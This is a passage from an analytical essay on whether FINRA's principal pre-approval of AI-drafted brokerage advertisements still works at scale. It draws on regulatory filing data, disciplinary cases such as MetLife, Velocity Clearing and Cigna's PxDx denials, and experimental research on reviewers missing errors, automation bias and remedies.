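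If a model repeats the same mistake in every message it drafts, reading one message closely is an easy way to find it. This complicates a popular argument against message-by-message approval. Gupta, a data scientist who works on financial models, told FINRA in a comment letter that when a model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them "is theater", because the risk lies in the untested system that produced them. That objection is much stronger for faults that appear in only a few messages out of thousands.

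### Whether a lower fault rate helps

A better model helps a great deal if the firm doesn't use it to write more. With 72 drafts a day and ten minutes to review each, cutting the fault rate from 5% to 0.5% means that a fault is released every fourteen working days instead of about every day and a half.

Growth in volume can cancel the improvement. In Naito's example, a review agency halves its error rate through better screening but receives three times as many applications, so harmful approvals rise by half. In the brokerage example, volume grows a hundredfold and principals also catch a much smaller share of faults. To release no more faults from 7,200 drafts than from 72, the firm would need to cut the fault rate from 5% to about 0.01%. Even that would be enough only if principals stayed just as alert when faults became rare.

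Personalization is a more favourable case, because each customer still receives only one message. If a firm sends 5,000 people either a single advertisement or 5,000 separate variants, and each draft has a 5% chance of being faulty, the expected number of customers who would get a faulty message without review is 250 in both cases. Ten minutes of review on the single advertisement reduces that number to 50, while 8.6 seconds on each variant reduces it only to 243. A model with a 1% fault rate would make up for the lost review, leaving about 49 customers with a faulty message. Whether a lower fault rate can protect investors despite the shorter reviews therefore depends heavily on whether the extra drafts replace existing messages or add to them. A fivefold improvement is enough when they replace existing messages, but the 7,200-draft example, where they add to them, needs an almost five-hundredfold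 improvement.

### Productivity and full checking

Relins and Birks argue that an organisation can't have both the productivity that AI promises and full human judgement over the same work. To find an error in an AI-written analysis, a reviewer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the AI wasn't needed, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the AI was supposed to save.

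The argument is strongest for the long police analyses that Relins and Birks have in mind. An email about a bond fund is often much easier to check than to write. The principal can check the withdrawal terms against the prospectus, for example. Omissions are harder to catch, since noticing that an important risk is missing requires much of the knowledge needed to write the email properly.

Reviewing every draft in full reduces the time saved by AI drafting but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a writer spends 50 minutes on an email and a principal spends ten minutes reviewing it. If a model writes the draft instantly, the total falls from 60 minutes to ten, a sixfold speedup with no cut in review time. A firm that sends 72 such emails a day would save the work of ten writers. The speedup is much smaller when drafting takes up little of the total time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper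 on chip design, considers a task in which drafting takes 20% of the total time. Making the drafting 20 times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of only 1.235, and instant drafting would raise that to just 1.25.

Checking a draft can also take more time than generating it with AI saves. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a paper on software engineering, puts the break-even point where the extra effort of reviewing and integrating AI output equals the time saved by generating it. Bartolucci and Vivo add the work caused by mistakes found later, which for a brokerage firm would include handling complaints and corrections. In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if it handles a large enough share of the tasks and review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

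A firm can pass that test and still overload its principals, because AI mostly saves other people's time. The ten writers can't use the time they save to approve advertisements unless they register as principals. Principals didn't write the drafts before, so AI drafting saves them no time, and they have more to read when volume grows. The firm in the example can produce cheaper emails and still check them all, but it can't send a hundred times as many unless it hires proportionately more principals.

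### Approval as a limit on output

A defender of the current rule could accept this arithmetic and still reject the conclusion that pre-approval has become unworkable. If a qualified person must read each advertisement before the firm uses it, the firm can publish only as much as it can check. A firm that can properly review 72 drafts a day should send no more than 72, and if its marketing department has to wait, the rule is working as intended. A firm that wants to send more can pay for more principals, so the business that profits from the advertising bears the cost. NASAA takes a similar position on FINRA's rules in general, urging FINRA not to favour particular technologies or business models or to weaken existing safeguards.

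Naito makes the case for capping the total time an institution's reviewers spend, for example at 100 hours a week, and carrying unfinished items over to the next week. The institution would use its own records to set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise, and would use seeded errors to check that reviewers remain careful. Overload would then create a queue that managers can see, rather than an unnoticed decline in the quality of review. Some institutions already limit submissions directly. In 2026, arXiv, an online repository of research papers, restricted each submitter to two submissions a month.

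Naito's argument concerns institutions that accept submissions from anyone. The Japan Patent Office, for instance, received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and could not control how many people applied. A brokerage firm's managers, however, decide how many drafts the marketing department produces and how many principals review them. Naito's analysis therefore does not cover brokerages, but a limit on volume is easier to justify there because the firm would be restricting only itself.

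Pre-approval limits how much a firm sends only if principals read each draft carefully, and Rule 2210 sets no minimum reading time. Principals can instead clear the queue by skimming. NASAA reports that state examiners regularly find firms treating the review of supervisory reports as a box to check. To make approval a dependable limit, a regulator would probably have to cap each principal's daily workload, as some other regulated fields do, or require firms to test what share of faulty drafts their principals catch.

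A limit holds back useful messages as well as bad ones. FINRA expects that relaxing pre-approval could lead to more communications, and more specific ones, that help investors find products suited to their needs and risk tolerance. A firm with a fixed number of approvals can use them on its most useful drafts, but it may prefer the drafts that sell the most.

Firms could also change what they write to get around the limit. Naito cites evidence that after the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, applicants made fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. A brokerage limited to 72 approvals a day could pack several funds into one brochure, which would take longer to review properly. It could also promote through individually written messages and treat them as correspondence.

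## What records of real sign-off regimes show

FINRA's staff review filings that a principal at the firm has already had to approve. The results of those reviews are the closest thing to a public record of what principals let through. FINRA published the results for 2023 to 2025 in its July 2026 notice.

| Filings | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filings after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
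| Fund communications filed after first use | 150,295 | 10% |
| All filings before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| New members' first-year filings | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons filed before first use | 1,315 | 13% |

These percentages come to about 17,300 noncompliant filings after first use and 1,080 before it. Over three years, principals approved roughly 18,000 communications that FINRA staff then found noncompliant, and investors could already see most of them. A firm has ten business days to file after first use, and the staff took another 15 on average to respond in 2025, down from 38 in 2023. Even at the 2025 pace, a faulty advertisement could run for five weeks before the firm heard from FINRA.

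New firms account for nearly all of the difference between the 24% noncompliance rate for pre-use filings and the rate for post-use filings, so the 24% figure is not good evidence that principals do worse with material that firms file in advance. New firms made 29% of the pre-use filings and about 82% of the noncompliant ones. The rate for the other 3,206 pre-use filings is about 6%, which is lower than the rate for post-use filings.

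Inexperience is a likelier cause of the new firms' poor record than volume, since the 1,295 filings came from 153 members, an average of eight or nine each. FINRA takes the high rate as a sign that first-year review benefits new firms. New members' filings also include web pages that an established firm might never have to submit, which could also help explain the high rate. A principal may also check a piece less carefully knowing that FINRA will read it before any investor does.

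### Why no catch rate follows

The 10% is the share of approved communications that turned out to be faulty. The catch rate also depends on how many faulty drafts principals stopped or corrected, which the filings do not record. Suppose a firm abandons every draft its principal refuses. If 10% of drafts are faulty and the principal catches none, 10% of the filings will be faulty. A principal who catches 80% of faults would produce the same result if about 36% of drafts were faulty. Out of 1,000 drafts, 357 would be faulty. The principal would stop 286 of those, leaving 71 faulty communications among the 714 approved, or 10%.

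The figures are also an imperfect measure of the faults that principals missed. FINRA counts any filing that is not fully compliant as noncompliant, so a technical lapse counts as much as a misleading claim about returns, and the notice doesn't separate them. Some cases may be disagreements between a principal and FINRA staff, and firms had already complained to FINRA that its reviews were inconsistent.

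The filings are also not a random sample of what firms send. FINRA counted only required filings, and 87% of those made after first use concern funds. A few large filers probably made most of the filings, since the mean number per member is far above the median. A principal's record with fund brochures, which follow detailed rules on fees and performance, may poorly predict the same principal's record with social media posts about opening an account.

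FINRA also doesn't separate AI drafts from human ones, so we can't tell from the data whether principals approve more faults when a model writes the draft. FINRA nevertheless uses the 13% rate for fund rankings to support letting firms file those rankings after use.

### Applications and emails that supervisors passed

Disciplinary orders describe how sign-off failed at individual firms, though the firms usually settle without admitting or denying the findings. Regulators write orders only about failures they have found, so the orders are a biased sample and can't show how often sign-off fails.

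The most informative case concerns annuity applications rather than advertising. ThinkAdvisor's *MetLife Securities to Pay $25M to FINRA Over ‘Negligent’ VA Replacements* (2016) reports that on 3 May 2016 MetLife Securities agreed to pay a $20 million fine and $5 million to customers. The firm had been replacing customers' variable annuities, insurance contracts whose value depends on investments, with new ones that were typically more expensive. A principal reviewed each application, and principals approved 99.79% of those they received. Using a random sample, FINRA found that 72% of the 35,500 applications approved between 2009 and 2014 misstated or omitted a material fact about the costs or guarantees of the customer's existing contract. Every such error made the replacement look better than it was.

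The firm's principals refused about 75 applications and, based on FINRA's estimate of the fault rate, approved about 25,600 faulty ones. Even if every application they refused was faulty, they stopped only about 0.3% of the faulty applications.

The workload doesn't look impossible. The firm approved about 24 applications per working day, so two principals working six hours a day could have spent half an hour on each. FINRA found that the principals did not consider the contracts' relative costs and guarantees, and that the firm had not given them reasonable guidance or training on its bestselling annuity feature. The firm also had a strong reason not to look closely, because replacements brought in at least $152 million in gross commission over six years, about six times the $25 million it paid. Lack of knowledge and the firm's incentives therefore explain this case better than volume does.

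A later case shows the same gap in principals' knowledge. FINRA (2026) reports in its June 2026 disciplinary actions a $450,000 fine and about $994,000 in restitution from Ameriprise Financial Services. The firm had not given its principals enough guidance to judge whether customers exchanging annuities would benefit from a feature that carried higher fees. It sold the exchanges to 114 customers, at an average extra cost of $8,719 each.

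A case on the same list involves emails closer to what a language model might draft. A representative of Great Point Capital, a Chicago firm, sent more than a thousand emails to retail customers about private placements (investments sold outside the public markets). The emails contained misleading, exaggerated or promissory statements, many left out the risks, and dozens falsely described the sender as an investment banker. FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* describes an unnamed firm's settlement with matching details. It reports that the firm's review software flagged 130 of the emails, and that supervisory staff marked them all as compliant without escalating any.

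This is almost an accidental seeded-fault test. Catching none of 130 independent seeded emails would give 95% confidence that the catch rate was below 3%. But one person wrote all of these emails and perhaps only a few people reviewed them, so they weren't independent, and the result is weak evidence about reviewers elsewhere. It does show that software can find the right messages and still have no effect if the person who receives them simply clears them.

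Volume is again a weak explanation. At five minutes each, the 130 emails would have taken less than 11 hours to read. FINRA's summary doesn't cover how the firm paid its supervisors or what happened to anyone who held up a sale, so the role of incentives is unclear. The risk of detection was evidently low, though. The firm acted against the representative only after a regulator's request prompted an internal investigation. The firm's $250,000 fine also covered poor surveillance of trading.

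MCAP, a New York firm, let some principals review their own messages, and over about seven years it failed to reasonably review thousands of messages that its principals sent or received. FINRA fined it $125,000 in April 2026 for these failures and for failing to supervise two business lines. People have a reason to approve their own emails even without a pay incentive or a heavy workload. One former principal also used a colleague's user ID and password to submit forms to FINRA, which made the colleague appear responsible for more than 75 of them. An approval log can misidentify the reviewer in the same way if the firm doesn't control who uses each login.

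### Alerts that firms closed in bulk

The role of volume is clearest in the case of Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker-dealer. The items under review were alerts from software that looks for manipulative trading, such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders intending to cancel them. Alerts differ from drafts because the trade has already happened and many alerts are false, but closing an alert unread is much like approving a draft unread.

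The Cboe BYX Exchange's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025), which took effect on 16 September 2025, reports that Velocity's software produced nearly 150,000 alerts from December 2019 to June 2023, or about 165 per working day. The firm closed more than 147,000 of them without any investigation. Compliance staff often closed hundreds or thousands in one day, and nobody reviewed their decisions afterwards. The firm also left at least 10,000 more alerts unopened, all from a test for prearranged trading that it had switched on in December 2022.

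Velocity then bought a new surveillance system, which has produced about 15.2 million alerts since July 2023, roughly a hundred times as many as before and in a shorter period. The firm again closed nearly all the alerts it dealt with without examining them, and more than 5.2 million were still waiting in early 2025. The exchange attributed the failure to the volume of alerts, the lack of staff and the absence of written guidance and training.

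Volume made proper review impossible under the second system, but it doesn't fully explain the lack of proper review under the first. If an alert takes ten minutes, 165 a day would need about five full-time reviewers, which a clearing firm could presumably have budgeted for. The firm chose neither to employ them nor to tune the software to raise fewer alerts. Velocity's fine totalled $1 million, divided among FINRA and twelve exchanges. Spread over the 147,000 alerts alone, that is less than $7 each, probably less than the cost of investigating them. The firm must also pay an independent consultant and faces bad publicity, but the fine seems not to have made neglect more expensive than compliance.

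Compensating customers can cost a firm more than the fine. In April 2026 J.P. Morgan Securities accepted a $3.25 million fine after FINRA found that it had not reasonably acted on thousands of supervisory alerts about one representative's customers. The representative had traded without written authority and used borrowed money. When markets fell in March 2020, some customers had to sell at steep losses. The firm has paid more than $55 million to customers who complained, about 17 times the fine. Liability on that scale gives a firm good reason to read its alerts, but it depends on customers who lose a lot of money and can trace the loss to the firm. A retail investor who bought a slightly worse fund because of an unbalanced email is unlikely to sue.

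The case also differs from Velocity's in how many alerts concerned one person's customers. A reviewer who judged and closed each alert separately might have missed the pattern, but a supervisor who saw them together would have had much stronger grounds to intervene.

### Posts that no principal approved

Some firms have skipped approval. Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024, M1 Finance became the first firm FINRA disciplined over its supervision of social media influencers. Between January 2020 and April 2023, about 1,700 influencers promoted the firm's brokerage accounts, using graphics and a guide M1 supplied. Customers opened and funded more than 39,400 accounts through their links. FINRA found that M1 neither reviewed the posts before use nor kept copies, and fined it $850,000.

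One influencer told viewers that they could repay a margin loan (money borrowed from the broker to buy securities) whenever they liked. In fact, the broker can demand more collateral at any time and sell the customer's securities without contacting them first. A principal who knew the product could easily have caught that claim. This is decent evidence that there are faults for pre-approval to catch, but it doesn't show that M1's principals would have read the posts carefully if the firm had sent them any.

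FINRA doesn't say how many posts there were. If each influencer had made ten, the firm would have had about 20 to approve each working day, which is burdensome but manageable. The incentives look more important than the workload. M1 paid influencers a flat fee for every funded account, with no cap, so they had a financial incentive to be persuasive but none to be balanced. The fine was less than $22 per new account, which may well be less than M1 expected to earn from each customer.

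In a second case, in November 2024, a New Jersey broker-dealer accepted a $750,000 fine, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the settlement (Orrick, 2024). The broker-dealer had paid influencers whose messages were misleading and promissory, and no registered principal had reviewed the messages. The fine also covered poor record-keeping, unfiled options communications, and privacy notices not sent to about 450,000 customers, so the amount attributable to the missing approvals is unknown.

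Skipped approvals should be easier for an examiner to detect than nominal ones, because the firm has no approval record to show. M1's case did come out of a targeted examination of how firms acquire customers through social media. Great Point's supervisors, however, had recorded every flagged email as compliant, and an examiner would have had to read the emails to learn otherwise.

### Robo-signing in the mortgage crisis

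The best-known case of mass sign-off in American finance involved foreclosure affidavits. In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a home from a borrower who has stopped paying, and usually proves the debt with an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the loan. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, employees signed so many of these affidavits that the practice became known as robo-signing.

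Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified in December 2009 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is roughly one a minute through an eight-hour day. In a Maine case the following June, he testified that he checked little beyond the borrower's name, the figures and his own authority to sign, and did not check whether the exhibits were attached. When such testimony became widely known in the autumn of 2010, GMAC and other large lenders suspended foreclosures in many states.

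Part of the problem was that foreclosures had risen far beyond what lenders' staff could handle, but weak penalties also helped the practice survive. A Florida court sanctioned GMAC over false affidavits in 2006, and GMAC kept using them. In the Maine case, the court awarded the homeowner legal costs but held no one in contempt. Such an award is small for a company that files thousands of foreclosures, most of them uncontested.

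In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses. Its terms required people who sign affidavits to have personal knowledge of the facts. They also barred servicers from paying staff or contractors by volume in ways that encouraged haste over care. The governments evidently thought that requiring personal knowledge would not be enough if pay still rewarded speed.

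Robo-signing also shows that an approval can be worthless even when most of the approved items are right. In 2011 federal banking regulators reported on about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 servicers. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the regulators found only a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead. The sworn statements existed to protect the borrowers in those few cases, but Stephan could have signed thousands of accurate affidavits without catching a single false one.

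### Cigna's one-second denials

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors employed by the health insurer Cigna had signed off more than 300,000 payment denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. The report drew on internal company documents and interviews with former employees. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna used a process called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), in which software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial.

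Former doctors told ProPublica that they signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. According to a company spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. All 300,000 denials would have taken doctors 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

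Cigna Healthcare (2023) replied that the process speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, takes place after treatment, and never denies anyone care. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* adds that the company automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company also told critics that unmatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. That limit doesn't show how long the physician spends on each claim, and it is consistent with the former doctor's description.

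Cigna can reasonably argue that a doctor may have nothing to add when its policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the submitted diagnosis isn't one of them. But diagnosis codes can leave out relevant facts. Cigna refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, although the test confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. About seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and appeals wouldn't either, since Cigna itself estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

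In this case, cheap sign-off made the volume possible. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many of these small claims without review because a proper denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Company officials expected this to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or $135 per denial. At $200 each, individual reviews would have cost more than $3.5 million and wiped out the saving. Requiring doctors to read each file would therefore have made most of these denials cost more than they saved, just as careful pre-approval would limit how many advertisements a brokerage could send.

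The evidence on personal incentives is disputed. ProPublica reported that medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says the doctors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients, such as employers. Both could be true, since a scorecard can push doctors to work quickly without rewarding a particular decision, but when the software has already proposed denial, working quickly means accepting it.

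Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that three of the six named plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had sworn to this, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against it. The judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and violations of California's unfair competition law to proceed. Courthouse News attributed the decision to let those claims proceed to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. The surviving claims therefore concern whether Cigna gave patients the individual review it had promised.

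In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, filed in May 2025, Cigna also calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It argues that doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that experts had already developed from the medical literature. Cigna says the doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it.

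More than three years after the report, Cigna has faced legal costs and bad publicity over PxDx, but no court has decided whether its doctors' sign-off counted as review. By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and the court had set trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

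## Experiments on people who check drafts and alerts

Because researchers plant the errors in an experiment, they know how many there are and can measure what share reviewers catch, which disciplinary records don't show. No published experiment appears to have tested FINRA principals. The nearest evidence comes from doctors who approve AI-written replies to their patients.

### Doctors approving AI-written replies

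Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a secure website, or patient portal, and some now have a language model draft the reply. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it. Biro, Handley and colleagues tested this kind of review in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), published in npj Digital Medicine. Twenty practising primary care physicians worked through a simulated inbox of 18 messages, and four of the AI drafts contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

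Qualified people doing a familiar task therefore caught the errors about one time in three. They didn't miss them because errors were rare, since at least a fifth of the drafts were faulty. In roughly a quarter of cases, a physician edited a faulty draft but left the error in, which is another reason not to treat edits as proof of checking. However, the study had only 20 physicians and four errors, so the true rate could be quite different, and no real patients were at risk.

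Doctors seem much choosier in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and in the live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 real drafts at Stanford Health Care, of which clinicians had used only 132 (8%). Error-checking software found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so the clinicians were filtering to some extent. The software's counts are rough, though. In a subset of 100 messages, it found errors in 36, while a physician found errors in 57.

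Clear mistakes, such as the wrong patient's name, were less common in the used drafts, while some subtle omissions, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so this difference comes from a few cases at most. It is still what one would expect, because a busy reader can see a wrong name on the page but has to think of a missing warning unprompted.

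The Stanford figures probably overstate how freely principals would refuse drafts. A doctor who dislikes a draft can discard it and write two sentences instead, but a principal who refused 92% of drafts would stop the campaign and draw complaints from marketing.

Careful editing also uses up much of the time AI drafting saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, that editing a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* describes a small randomized trial at a Kyoto hospital that 17 doctors completed. Doctors who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries 59 seconds faster on average than those who wrote their own, with a confidence interval from 151 seconds faster to 32 seconds slower.

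Human review of machine-written text can work well. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a language model's mistakes may be harder to catch because they usually read smoothly, while a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical.

### Lawyers checking text

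Lawyers also sign documents that AI has drafted, but Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds no body of evidence on how often they catch the errors. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case that a lawyer can look up, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the draft never mentions. Williams argues, much as Relins and Birks do, that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work. That is a little too strong for fund advertising, where a principal can check the draft against a list of required disclosures, but it holds for a material risk that is specific to one fund and not on any list.

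Most existing experiments test software that helps a person check. In a default judgment, a court rules against someone who never answered the lawsuit, so a reviewer has to confirm that the creditor's documents meet the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared reviewers working alone with reviewers whose software cited the relevant passages. The citations raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88% to 94%, and cut review time by over 25%. Errors about the balance owed fell by 62%.

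Whether AI help saves time depends on its form. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while one-sentence AI summaries made no difference. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Norkute and others in which two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints, a task quite similar to a principal's. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the time per document from 148 seconds to 83. It also increased the employees' trust in the summaries, which would be a benefit only if the summaries were reliable.

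### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

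People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner. They also want stronger evidence before they report one, and Wolfe and colleagues attribute most of the effect to this caution in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). In their experiments, people could still tell targets from other objects just as well but became more reluctant to say "yes". The equivalent would be a principal who calls marketing about a doubtful sentence on withdrawals in a week of bad drafts but approves the same sentence after 300 clean ones.

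Later experiments found effects of different sizes. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared, which suggests that many of the misses were slips by people pressing "no" out of habit. In *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers, if the task resembled searching luggage. An "undo send" button might therefore help a principal who clicked too fast, but not one who never noticed the fault.

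The best evidence from working professionals comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it to a clinic's ordinary workload over several months, so that cancers stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same cases in one session where half showed cancer. The effect of rarity therefore extends beyond students to specialists with legal duties to real patients.

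Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found a similar pattern with email in *Hacking the Human*. Volunteers sorted messages of which 20%, 5% or 1% carried a cyberattack, and they detected a smaller share of the attacks when attacks were rarer. Spotting a malicious email takes less reading than judging whether a fund advertisement is balanced, but it is much more like that task than finding a hammer in a cluttered picture is.

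### Attention over a long session

In the classic 1948 experiment on fading attention, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in the second. Psychologists call this decline a vigilance decrement.

The decline in vigilance over time may matter less for principals than people assume. Mackworth's watchers couldn't pause the clock, whereas a principal can take breaks between drafts. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) looked for the decline among working radiologists in a British trial of nearly 1.2 million women. Two readers examine each screening mammogram, usually going through the batch in the same order. If both tire towards the end, the last women get two tired readers, and reversing the order for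 one reader should find more cancers. Reversing the order did not increase detection, which was about 0.88% either way.

Approving drafts all day also risks the "approval fatigue" that Mitchell and colleagues discuss, in which people who must keep clicking to let an AI system continue stop paying attention to what they approve. This comes from repetition more than from hours worked, so a short shift wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Their paper reviews other research and gives no measurement of the effect.

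### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias has the largest measured effects of the three. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

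| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Warning people about the risk may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice after researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

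The effect is smaller but still clear when people can choose whether to consult the AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. About 70% consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered suggestions with planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

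People also defer more as checking gets harder, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. Principals therefore probably defer more on fairness and balance than on withdrawal terms they can look up.

Not every study finds deference. In the trial behind *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. They did hardly better than chance, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. The researchers planted no errors, so the analysis can't show what share of errors physicians would catch. Physicians who see the patient also have their own source of information, which a principal reading an advertisement lacks until they open the prospectus.

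### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, humans and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). They did better than people working without AI, by 0.64 standard deviations.

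The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI's help produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In a study of bird identification, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Combining people and AI produced losses in tasks that asked for a decision. It did better in tasks that asked people to create something, but those made up only about a tenth of the effects.

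Approving a draft is a decision task, so the average result is discouraging for pre-approval. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have improved so much since then that the AI would now outperform people in many more tasks. But the principal's task differs from most of those in the meta-analysis. The experiments usually had one question with one answer, and a person could make the AI's answer worse as easily as better. A principal who refuses a sound draft delays the email but misleads no investor. A principal may also have information the model was not given, such as a change to the fund's withdrawal terms last week. People with more knowledge of birds than the AI improve its answers, and principals with more knowledge of the fund could do the same.

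### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most popular proposal is to make people judge before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who were given the suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed some, and they liked these designs least. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method evidently makes people more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good.

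In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) build the same step into software for evaluating documents, but they didn't measure its effect. Reviewers must finish their own assessment before they can open the AI's. A principal can't judge an email before seeing it, but could write down the fund's fees, main risks and withdrawal terms from the prospectus before opening the draft. That would help most with catching omissions, because the principal would know what the email should include.

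A warning attached to an individual item can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which were deliberately wrong in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light may account for the whole improvement. A principal who learns to trust green lights might also stop reading the drafts rated green, and six cases are too few to show whether that happens.

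The explanations that Green criticises have worked less well than the citations in the default judgment software, perhaps because reviewers follow citations back to the documents.

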